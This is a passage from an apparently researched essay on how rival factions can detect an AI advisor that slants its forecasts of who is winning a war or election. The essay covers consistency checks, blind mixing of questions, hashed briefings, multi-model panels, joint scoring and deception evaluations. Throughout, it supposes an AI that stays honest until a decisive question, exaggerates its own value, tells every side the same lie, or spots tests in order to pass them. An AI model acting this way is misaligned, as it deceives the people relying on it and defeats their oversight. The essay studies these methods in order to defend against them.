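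The same correction would remove a deliberate slant if the AI slanted all its answers in the same way. If the AI responded by slanting more, A could see this from later outcomes and adjust the multiplier. A strategic AI would therefore do better to answer most questions honestly and slant only a few important ones, where a correction based on its record would have no effect.

Hedging also gives that AI an excuse. If it gives A a 50% chance of winning a war that A is winning easily, and A's staff challenge the estimate, it can reply that language models are known to be cautious. A clean record would weaken this excuse, since an AI that makes confident forecasts about grain prices and elections has less reason to hedge about the war.

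### Honest until it matters

Suppose an AI has answered 1,000 questions honestly, and A then asks it about A's chances of winning a war. The true chance is 90%, but the AI says 50%. The lie adds 0.16 to the AI's expected score on that question, but only about 0.00016 to its average over the whole record. In the log-odds model used earlier, the lie almost quadruples the most that A should pay for help.

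The outcome would not expose the lie either. A loss would make the AI look wise, and A's leaders could easily put a win down to luck, because a win is only 1.8 times as likely under a 90% chance as under a 50% chance.

The long honest record makes the lie more effective because A's leaders have learned to rely on the AI. The West Point cadets described earlier were also more willing to follow an advisor they believed had been extensively tested.

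An AI that expects to sell advice for decades risks losing business if it lies, because A might catch it, stop listening and warn others. This gives the AI a reason to be honest when a lie is easy to detect, or when future business is worth more than what it would gain by lying. The incentive is weak when a single outcome can't show whether the AI lied. It is weaker still if the AI expects to gain so much from this contest, such as control of A's weapons, that it will no longer need anyone's trust.

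A could avoid this problem by testing the AI on 200 wars like its own, but a country may fight only one such war in a generation. A can't easily use historical wars instead, because the AI has read how they ended. Alur and colleagues call this foreknowledge bias, and found that even a system searching only for old news could pick up hints of what came later. An AI could also answer honestly about the Franco-Prussian War, where it would lose nothing by doing so, and still slant its assessment of a current war.

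A good forecasting record on other subjects may not show that an AI is honest about who is winning. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but on some very important subjects the forecasts were consistently too high or too low. An AI can likewise be well calibrated on average and biased on important subjects, as these crowds were even without a common motive.

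A forecasting record may be an especially poor guide to an AI's honesty when the race is between AI companies. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. If a company asked an AI with an excellent record whether a rival was about to overtake it, the AI could answer honestly and still be badly wrong.

People can also use doubts of this kind as an excuse to ignore unwelcome forecasts. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI development, with technical checks on data centres, and got answers of 1% and 2.2%. The blog's author, whose movement is working for such a treaty, decided that the question was outside the range where these systems are likely to be good. He admitted that this looked bad, since he had just predicted that other people would be too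 stubborn to trust AI forecasters.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Some forecasts can't be tested because people act on them. If the AI tells A that an attack would probably fail, and A calls off the attack, nobody will learn whether the AI was right. An AI trying to stop A from attacking could give this forecast every time without harming its record.

An AI can have a good forecasting record and still exaggerate the value of its own help. Suppose that faction A has a 90% chance of winning without the help and 96% with it. The AI says "50% without me, 96% with me", and A buys the help. A can then check only the 96%, which is accurate, because it never sees what would have happened without the help. If the AI said the same thing to a hundred factions in A's position and they all bought its help, about 96 would win and its record would be perfectly calibrated, even though it had claimed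 that its help added 46 percentage points instead of 6.

The lie is exposed only if some factions refuse the AI's help. If those factions won nine times out of ten, that would be evidence that the AI's claim of "50% without me" was false. But the factions that refuse may be the ones that already know they are strong, so the AI could say that their success proves nothing about the others.

Conditional forecasts like these, which state what will happen if someone takes a certain action, are also harder for honest systems. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay it many times to see what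 would have happened otherwise.

A faction could test its own advisor this way. It could ask the AI how much its help would add to one side's chances in a saved game, then play the game repeatedly with and without that help. This would reveal an AI that habitually exaggerates its own value, but it could miss one that cared only about real contests, which would have no reason to exaggerate in a game.

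Outside games, A can get some of the same evidence by leaving small decisions to chance. A political party could use the AI's campaign plan in a random half of its districts and compare the votes. An army could do the same with supply convoys. Few leaders would decide at random whether to accept help they think will save them from defeat, so the largest claims about the AI's value would remain untested.

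### Making a slant more expensive

A faction can build up a forecasting record for an AI from a single war by asking it 200 questions about that war. It could ask whether B will still hold a certain town on 1 March, whether B will lose more than 50 tanks this month, and whether B's factories will deliver the shells its government has promised. In an election, a party could ask about polls, donations, turnout and local votes. The ForecastBench questions about riots and military casualties show that such questions can have clear answers.

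People should write these sub-questions and decide the answers through an independent channel. Otherwise the AI could choose questions on which it had no reason to lie, or report outcomes that matched its forecasts. It may also write flawed questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes trials in which AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or had ambiguous criteria for deciding the answer.

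A also needs to ask many questions, because answers about the same war tend to be correlated. If B's army collapses, it will lose the town, the tanks and the shells at once, and a forecaster who missed the collapse will be wrong about all three. Suppose that A asks ten questions a week and that the errors within each week have a correlation of 0.2. A then needs about 2.8 times as many questions as it would if the errors were independent. Detecting a constant 10-point slant would take about 550 questions, or just over a year, and many wars end sooner than that.

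The AI could still answer these questions honestly and slant only its answers to the ones that A's leaders act on. A can make this harder by mixing the two kinds so that the AI can't tell them apart. If one question in twenty will guide a real decision, the AI must then slant all twenty to be sure of slanting that one. A would need about 200 resolved questions to detect a 10-point slant, instead of the 78,000 it would need if the AI slanted only one in twenty.

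The number of questions A needs depends heavily on how well the AI can guess which one is real. If it can narrow the real question down to five of the twenty, it needs to slant only those five, and A would need about 3,100 questions. A real question might stand out because it arrives at midnight, comes with secret documents or concerns a bridge that A's army is approaching. A's staff would have to give their decoys the same features, and AI models can already recognise tests to some extent.

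Blind mixing works best for decisions A makes often, such as where to send reserves or which districts to canvass. It can't disguise a question about who will win the whole war, because A asks no similar questions. An AI could accurately predict B's losses, shell production and territory for a year and still give B an even chance of victory when those predictions suggested B would lose.

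## Can a slant be found before the contest is decided?

A's staff can notice during a war if an AI's verdict on it doesn't fit the AI's other forecasts. A consistency check tests whether an advisor's answers to logically related questions fit together, so it doesn't require knowing the outcome. It can expose an AI that contradicts itself, but not one that tells everybody the same false story.

### Betting against the answers

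*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns ten rules of probability into tests. The simplest rule, negation, requires the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't to add up to 100%. The conjunction rule limits the chance that two things both happen, so an AI that gives B's ally a 30% chance of entering the war can't consistently give a 40% chance that the ally enters and B wins. Under the conditional probability rule, the chance that the ally enters, multiplied by the chance that B wins if it does, must equal the chance that both happen.

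Paleka and colleagues measure how badly a set of answers breaks a rule by calculating how much a bettor could be certain of winning by betting against those answers. Suppose exactly one of A and B must win a contest, and the AI tells each that its chance of winning is 38%. If those chances were prices, a ticket paying $1 if A wins would cost 38 cents, and so would a ticket on B. Anyone who bought both would pay 76 cents and collect $1 whoever won. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees a profit.

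At fixed prices the bettor could repeat this forever, so Paleka and colleagues imagine a bookmaker who changes the prices as people trade. Moving a price from p to p′ earns the bettor log(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. The bettor does best here by moving both prices to 50%. This earns log(0.50/0.38) dollars, or 27.4 cents, on the event that happens and loses 21.5 cents on the one that doesn't, for a guaranteed profit of 5.9 cents. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 1 cent or more as a failure. Answers of 50% and 60% to a question and its opposite would give a profit of roughly 1 cent.

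### Consistent is not the same as accurate

Models often failed these tests. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed the negation check on 58% of pairs built from forecasting websites and 52% of pairs built from news articles.

Paleka and colleagues also found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation between a forecaster's total arbitrage profit and its Brier score was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The conditional probability check had the highest correlation on the website questions, at 0.92. Its correlation on the news questions was 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for a version of the same check with three events. The negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where more consistent forecasters tended to be somewhat less accurate.

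Much of this may simply reflect better models being better at everything. Error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below those for arbitrage. (A second measure of inconsistency, which allows for random noise, did better, at 0.85 and 0.66.)

More recent models show a similar pattern. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked fifteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, for the chances that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges. The guaranteed profit against the least coherent model was about 100 times that against the most coherent, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Even so, the rankings by coherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Andrews and Sarkar warn that coherence isn't accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will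 rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

An AI that makes contests look close can pass even more easily, by answering 50% to everything. Paleka and colleagues point out that such a forecaster passes several of their checks, and by their definitions it passes seven of the ten. It fails the conditional probability check, because if A has a 50% chance and B has a 50% chance given A, the chance of both is 25%, not 50%.

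Developers can also make a model consistent without making it much more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) worked with a GPT-5.1 system that searches the news before answering. Moving its answers to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved its Brier score by only 2.8%. Training a second model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and reconcile them improved the score by 9.3% and cut consistency violations by 82–90%.

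*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) trains models directly on a penalty for answers that a bettor could exploit. Ordinary training in forecasting can also help. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), it reduced arbitrage violations by 15% overall but made those involving negation worse. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the most capable models give far fewer incompatible answers when asked the same question in different forms. As careless contradictions become rarer, a contradiction will be stronger evidence that something is wrong, but finding none will be weaker evidence of honesty.

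### When the factions compare notes

Two factions can run the negation check by showing each other what the AI told them. If it put each faction at 38%, the figures add up to only 76% and the AI needs to explain the shortfall, though it may have a good reason for it.

The advisor could say that the missing 24% is the chance of a stalemate. The factions can rule out that explanation by asking a question with exactly two possible answers, such as which army will hold the capital on 1 January.

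A single gap of 24 points doesn't prove deceit, because the advisor could also have been careless. In the raw forecasts that Yuan and colleagues started from, the average squared error on a question and its opposite was 0.047, equivalent to the two probabilities in every pair adding up to about 22 points more or less than 100%.

Small differences in how the two sides word their questions may widen the gap. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes to their questions to the model GPT-OSS-120B, and its answers became less coherent when the person asking mentioned feeling optimistic or having a phone battery at 70%. The factions should therefore compare many pairs of answers, both about their own war and about contests in which the AI has no stake. If the two answers in each pair add up to 76% on average for their own war and about 100% for other people's, carelessness doesn't explain the difference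 well.

Secrets are a subtler problem, because an AI that keeps each faction's secrets from the other can give two honest briefings whose chances of winning add up to far more or less than 100%. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) describes a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die, see only their own number, and win if it is the higher. Suppose both roll a 2. Counting a tie as half a win, an honest advisor who has seen only Alice's die would give her a 25% chance, and one who has seen only Bob's would give him 25%. If both roll a 5, both chances are 75%. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* summarises research by Bas and Schub on a case of this kind, in which secret allies push the sum of two states' estimates above 100%.

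The factions can avoid this by giving the AI the same file of shared evidence and asking it to use nothing else. The two figures should then add up to 100%, though they won't reflect what either side is hiding.

Comparing briefings catches careless or two-faced advice, but not an AI that tells both factions the same lie. If the true balance is 80 to 20 and the AI tells both factions 50%, the figures add up to 100% and a bettor can't make money from them. The AI also keeps most of its leverage, because it can offer each side an apparent gain of 23.1 points instead of 24.5.

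### Making a consistent lie harder to tell

A false verdict is easier to test if the AI has to give the estimates behind it. Suppose A's chances depend heavily on whether B's ally enters the war. The AI privately puts the chance of that at 20%, and A's chance of winning at 40% if the ally enters and 90% if it doesn't. A's overall chance is then

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.80

If the AI reports these components but says that A's overall chance is 50%, it contradicts itself. It could remove the contradiction by claiming that the ally is 80% likely to enter, since 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50. But A's diplomats may know better, and if the ally stays out, A will find out before the war ends.

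The AI could instead understate A's chance of winning without the ally, reporting 52.5% rather than 90%. That number is harder to check, so A's staff should ask what it depends on, and keep asking until they reach things they can count or observe, such as trained crews and fuel stocks. They should then check those through an independent channel.

This works better against one big lie than against many small ones. Suppose A will win only if twenty things go right in turn, each with a 98.9% chance once the earlier ones have. A's overall chance is 80%. If the AI lowers each estimate to 96.6%, the overall chance falls to 50%, although each estimate is off by only 2.3 points. A's staff would struggle to show that any one of them was wrong.

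Researchers who study debates between AIs call a similar worry the obfuscated arguments problem. An AI breaks a false claim into so many parts that nobody can find the faulty one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. An AI could split "this huge number has no factors" into claims about thousands of ranges of possible factors. If the number isn't prime, at least one claim is false, but finding it may be as hard as factoring the number. The paper proposes having a second AI assign probabilities to the parts. A's staff can also reduce the problem by choosing the components themselves and keeping them few.

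Rivals can also ask the AI in advance how different news would change its estimate. By the rules of probability, today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates it expects to give after the next piece of news, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose it puts A's chance of winning at 50% and says that B's spring offensive is equally likely to succeed or fail. If success would cut A's chance to 30%, failure must raise it to 70%.

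If the offensive then fails, the AI should give A a figure near 70%. It might say 50% again and cite a new danger, and once or twice it might be right. But an honest estimate shouldn't return to 50% after every piece of good news. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models revise their estimates more nearly as probability theory requires, so incompetence is becoming a weaker excuse. The AI could make a slant harder to detect by saying in advance that the offensive would move A's chance only to 48% or 52%, but A's generals could then dispute that specific claim.

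A's staff should put related questions to the AI in separate sessions with no shared memory, because an AI that can see all its answers can make them consistent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats coherence within one chat as a weaker test than coherence across independent sessions, and the difference can be large. When Andrews and Sarkar put all fourteen questions about a stock into a single query, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared.

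The sessions should also conceal which side is asking. A's staff could pose as B's officers and ask for B's chances, using accounts the AI can't trace. They would have to use only public evidence, since a secret document that only A could have would expose them. Suppose the AI tells them B's chances are 38%, and tells A's real leaders that A's chances are also 38%. The two figures should add up to 100%, so A has caught the slant without any help from B. This test catches only an AI that adjusts its answer to whoever is asking. It would miss one that follows a simple rule, such as halving every favourite's lead, because that AI can give both sides consistent answers without remembering earlier ones or guessing who is asking.

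### Sealed copies

Rivals have good reasons not to show each other their briefings. *Settlement Escrows* (Gertner and Miller, 1994) cites reports that lawyers often resist being the first to propose a settlement, for fear of signalling that their case is weak. A government that admits its advisor puts its chances at 38% could invite an attack. It might also alter the copy it hands over. If A changed its 38% to 60% to look strong, the two rivals' figures would add up to 98%, which would hide the AI's contradiction.

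Gertner and Miller propose that a neutral agent collect secret settlement offers from both sides of a lawsuit. If the defendant offers at least what the plaintiff demands, the case settles at the midpoint. Otherwise the agent says nothing, not even whether anyone made an offer. A neutral party could likewise collect both factions' briefings and announce only whether they contradict each other.

Even that announcement reveals something about the rival's figure. If A's own figure is 38% and the announced sum is between 90% and 110%, A can work out that B's figure is between 52% and 72%. Gertner and Miller's agent has a similar problem, because a defendant who makes a reasonable offer and hears nothing can infer that the plaintiff has a strong case. The neutral party could reveal less by checking a hundred questions and announcing only the average sum. It could also compare only briefings based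 on shared evidence, which contain no secrets.

Cryptography can reduce how much the factions must trust the neutral party. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a scheme under which North Korea could declare all its nuclear sites without immediately handing the United States a list of targets. North Korea would put the declaration through a hash function, which turns any document into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the document, or find a second document with the same code. North Korea would publish one code for the whole declaration and later reveal one site at a time, and anyone could confirm that each entry had been there from the start.

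A and B could exchange codes on the day they receive their briefings, then gradually reveal the briefings behind them, beginning with those about battles already over. They would need to attach a long random number to each briefing before hashing it. Otherwise, a rival could easily crack the code for a document that said only "38%" by hashing all 101 whole percentages and seeing which one matched.

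A code proves that nobody has changed a document since the day of the exchange, but not that the document was genuine then. Philippe and colleagues rely on inspectors to visit the declared sites. Here, the neutral party could similarly take copies directly from the company that runs the AI, or sit in on the sessions. It would also need every briefing, or a faction could leave out the awkward ones. Adding up the figures is simple arithmetic, and the neutral party should not use the AI that wrote the briefings to do it.

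## Can several AI systems check one another?

An AI that tells everyone the same false story can pass every consistency check, but another AI might contradict it. How much a second opinion helps depends on correlated error, the tendency of several systems to be wrong on the same questions in the same direction without coordinating.

Suppose two AIs answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong 12% of the time:

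0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

This affects how much A's leaders should trust the two AIs when they agree. If the errors are independent, the shared answer is right 94% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, it is right only 86% of the time, not much better than the 80% A would get from one AI.

Adding more AIs helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derived a formula for the chance that a whole panel gives the same wrong answer. For five AIs like these, the formula gives 5.9%, compared with 0.03% if their errors were independent.

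Averaging doesn't remove a shared slant either. If three AIs each give the favourite 10 points too little, their average will also be 10 points too low.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice exams. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong, since two good models will agree on most of the right answers. On the Helm leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

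Models from the same company overlapped more, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also overlapped more, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. For yes-or-no answers, it comes down to

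(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two correlated AIs in the example agree on 84% of questions, while independent ones would agree on 68%, so they score (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

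Those models are now old, but newer ones also overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

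where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and no number of such judges would be worth more than 1.8. Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of this, because a wrong reference answer makes all the accurate judges look wrong together.

AI systems also tend to make similar forecasting errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 questions from Metaculus and found an average error correlation of 0.77. That figure overstates the problem, because an unexpected outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently.

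Asking one model many times cannot replace asking a panel of models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate numerical quantities repeatedly. Averaging a model's answers removes the random variation between attempts but leaves its usual error on each question. These errors had a correlation of 0.83 across models, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme cases.

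### Where the overlap comes from

AI advisors can all get a question wrong because it is hard, so a shared error doesn't mean they share a bias. For example, a mutiny in B's army might surprise every advisor. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a Claude model were all wrong 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors had been independent. But a statistical model in which questions differed only in difficulty predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate.

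Developers also train their models on much of the same internet text, so a common mistake can end up in all of them. Spiro found that the models' average errors on five subjects resembled the errors that human forecasters made before ChatGPT's release (a correlation of 0.87). This suggests that the models may have picked up human biases, though five subjects are too few to establish it.

Some AI products share a base model. Kim and colleagues found that a Llama model that can read images chose the same wrong answer as a related text-only model 97% of the time. The figure was over 99% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two. A faction that consulted both would learn almost nothing more from the second, and might not know why.

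A developer can also train a model on another model's outputs. This is called distillation, and it can pass on mistakes along with skills. Goel and colleagues compared models from different developers partly to keep distillation from distorting their results, but a company can also distill another company's model. None of these studies measured how much of the overlap distillation causes.

Later stages of training may also make models' errors more similar. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend towards similar mistakes among models trained to follow instructions. But when Hossain and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three small models as judges, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

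### Reviewing another model's work

A faction can ask a second AI to look for mistakes in the first one's assessment. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Models were most useful when checking answers from a different model family and least useful when checking their own. More capable models were also more likely to approve wrong answers written by themselves or by models from the same family. Checking helped most in mathematics and logic, where a reviewer can verify each step, so it may help less with a judgement about who will win a war.

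A reviewer may also favour models similar to itself. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model mark other models' answers. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen model 41%.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a reviewer from another company finds errors that the original model misses. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, including code, tutorials and scripts for talks, with five deliberate errors in each. Song ran 900 review sessions using Claude itself, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. In the main comparison, the Claude reviewers did not see the conversation that had produced the work.

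One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (57%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (43%). But a single GPT-5.4 review also found 64. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer than Claude, rather than because it was a different model. The weakest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the original conversation.

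The two models also missed many of the same errors. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, but they would have found about 96 if their successes had been independent. The exact numbers are uncertain because a program identified which errors each review had found. It may have undercounted Claude's, since the planted errors were described in Korean and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

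A reviewer learns much less if it sees only another model's text. Suppose a scout reports "perhaps 20 to 60 tanks, seen through fog". One AI shortens this to "about 40 tanks", and another, which has only the summary, plans for exactly 40. United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake* argues that each handover removes context and adds confidence, so that people mistake the final answer for an independent check. The essay offers no measurements, but Song describes a pilot in which reviewers that could see earlier conclusions merely confirmed them.

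A's staff should therefore give the reviewer the scout's report as well as the summary. This can help even if the reviewer is the same model that wrote the summary. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a model checking a particular claim can look it up in the source and may find evidence that it missed when writing the original answer.

### Scoring two AIs against each other

A's leaders can test a forecast only for the option they choose, as with the earlier claim of "50% without me, 96% with me". Rewarding an AI for accuracy can therefore give it a reason to steer them towards options with more predictable results.

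In that example, A's true chance without help was 90%. Suppose the help is so expensive that A would buy it only for a gain of more than 10 points. If the AI tells the truth, A refuses the help, and the AI's expected Brier score is 0.09. If it says "50% without help, 96% with it", A buys the help and the AI's expected score improves to 0.04 (lower is better). So an AI that cared only about its score would exaggerate the value of the help, even if it gained nothing from the sale.

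Hudson (2024) showed in *Joint Scoring Rules* that A could remove this incentive by scoring two AIs, X and Y, against each other. Each receives the other's Brier score minus its own, so whatever one gains, the other loses. For each option, A's leaders believe the more favourable of the two forecasts, then choose the option that looks best.

If both AIs are honest, A refuses the help and both can expect to score zero. If X alone says "50% without help", A's leaders believe Y's 90% and still refuse. This tests X's false forecast, and X loses an average of 0.16 points, the square of its error of 0.4. If both AIs say 50%, A buys the help and both score zero. But Y could then do better by switching to 90%, because A would refuse the help and Y would gain the 0.16 points that X loses on average. Neither AI gains by steering A towards a more predictable result, because that would improve both AIs'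 accuracy equally.

Hudson's theorem covers any number of options and two or more predictors. In every equilibrium, the leaders choose the option they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities, and every predictor is honest about that option. The predictors gain nothing by lying about the other options, but the theorem doesn't guarantee their honesty there. Hudson also proved that, among scoring rules that treat all predictors and outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this result.

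Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A simulated decision maker chose actions based on a model's predictions, and the model could learn to influence those choices. Models trained on an ordinary accuracy score became good at predicting the results of the chosen actions but worse at predicting those of actions in general. With zero-sum scoring, predictions improved for all actions and the decision maker got better results. In a second experiment, zero-sum training reduced this influence in models that had already learned to exert it. The training worked best when two different predictions from the same model competed.

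The theorem assumes that the predictors care only about their scores. Suppose Y also hopes to sell A its help for $20 million. Y will correct X's exaggeration only if the 0.16 points are worth more to it than the sale. If X and Y both keep exaggerating, neither is penalized, because each scores zero, just as two honest AIs would.

The theorem also assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Real advisors make mistakes, and leaders who always believe the more favourable forecast will tend to choose plans that one advisor has overrated. Hudson showed that leaders with two predictors can average the forecasts instead, if their preferences meet a standard condition of rational choice. No one appears to have tested either version on real decisions.

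### Choosing a panel

A faction should choose advisors whose errors differ, but advisors from different companies or countries can still make similar errors. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to combine five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. They could use GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and a model they had trained for forecasting. The best combination used two forecasts from their own model and one each from GPT-5, Gemini and Grok. It left out Kimi, whose forecasts were close to those of GPT-5 and Gemini.

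Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, but the team's score fell most without it, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1. These figures are rough, since they come from only 113 questions and have no confidence intervals.

It may still be worth including models from different companies. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. Hossain and colleagues found no such difference among leading AI judges. The correlation was 0.40 between Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies. A Chinese and an American model might also have opposite biases in a dispute between their countries, and in theory opposite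 biases make a pair of advisors more informative. But models from different companies can also lean the same way, as they did on Ukraine.

A's staff can measure the overlap by asking each candidate several hundred questions with known answers and recording which ones they get wrong together. But a more independent panel isn't always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, which raised the panel's equivalent in independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, the mixed panel did better than those three, by 71.3% to 68.0%.

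Advisors can also be wrong together because they read the same misleading document. To reduce this risk, A could give satellite photographs to one AI, intercepted messages to another and prisoners' statements to a third. Agreement between them would then be stronger evidence that they are right, but disagreement would be weaker evidence of slanting, since honest advisors can reach different answers from different evidence. A could then give all three the complete file. Any large disagreement that remained would have to come from the AIs rather than from the evidence.

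Each AI should commit to an answer before it sees the others'. Liu compared ways of choosing among twelve attempted answers to each of 30 competition maths problems. When the model that had written the attempts scored them itself, it chose correctly on 9 problems. Choosing its most common answer gave 11 correct. A panel of four models that solved the problems separately chose correctly on 17, the most possible with those attempts. The panel's advantage was much smaller on graduate-level science questions. On a test of general knowledge with ten options per question, the whole panel agreed on a wrong answer 14% of the time.

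After the AIs have committed to their answers, A's staff can let them read one another's reasoning but should keep the original answers. If an AI moves towards the majority without citing new evidence, its revised answer shouldn't count as further confirmation.

The majority may also be wrong when one of the models is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not identify which one. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) suggests that on specialised questions, a well-supported minority answer may deserve more trust than a majority vote gives it.

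So A's staff should find out why the advisors disagree. In the earlier example, A's chances depend on whether B's ally enters the war. Three AIs might give A a 55% chance of winning and a fourth 80%, only because the three think the ally is 70% likely to enter and the fourth thinks it is 20% likely. A's diplomats can investigate directly whether the ally is likely to enter, and may discover that the three AIs all relied on the same newspaper story.

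## Can evaluations reveal that an AI intends to deceive?

Suppose A's AI advisor gives A a 55% chance of winning, but A's staff discover that the evidence supports 80%. They still don't know why the AI was wrong. It may have made a mistake, repeated what A's worried leaders already seemed to believe, or understated A's lead to make its help seem more necessary. The cause matters because it affects what the AI will do next. Better data may fix a mistake, but an AI that wants to seem necessary still has a reason to mislead A after A corrects one number.

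Researchers look for such motives with evaluations, in which they put a model in a prepared situation and record what it does.

### Mistakes, flattery and strategy

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as output that systematically causes or maintains false beliefs, whatever produced it. Much of it is a side effect of training. A model may invent a citation because training rewarded text that looked like one. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, usually arises because the people who rated the model's answers preferred agreement. Shi and colleagues call deception strategic only if there is evidence that the system has an objective, represents misleading the listener as a way to advance it, and chooses its output for that reason.

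Testers can't tell from a single answer which of these happened. Even flattery could be strategic, with a model agreeing with users to get good ratings. Testers therefore have to change the circumstances and see whether the answer changes. The table shows what they might expect from an advisor that has made a lopsided contest look close.

| What the testers change | Mistake | Sycophancy | Strategic slant |
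|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the AI gains if A thinks the contest is close | No effect | No effect | Estimate moves towards 50% when the AI gains |
| What A's leaders seem to believe | No effect | Estimate moves towards their belief | Little effect, unless flattery also pays |
| Whether A's leaders already know the balance | No effect | Slant probably shrinks | Slant shrinks, because it would fool nobody |

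Varying the AI's gain is the most useful of these, because it separates strategic slant from both alternatives.

A test that checks only an advisor's numerical estimate of who is winning would miss many of the ways the advisor can mislead. Shi and colleagues distinguish fabrication from omission and from "pragmatic distortion", misleading people with true statements through framing or emphasis. Their examples of strategic deception include feigned confidence and concealed doubt, both of which make an AI look more reliable than it is. An AI that gains from a close contest could feign confidence that the sides are even.

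All 50 surveyed benchmarks test for fabrication, but only 18% test for omission. Three touch on pragmatic distortion, but none focuses on it. Most existing tests would therefore be unlikely to catch an advisor that left out B's lack of trained missile crews.

### Giving a model a reason to mislead

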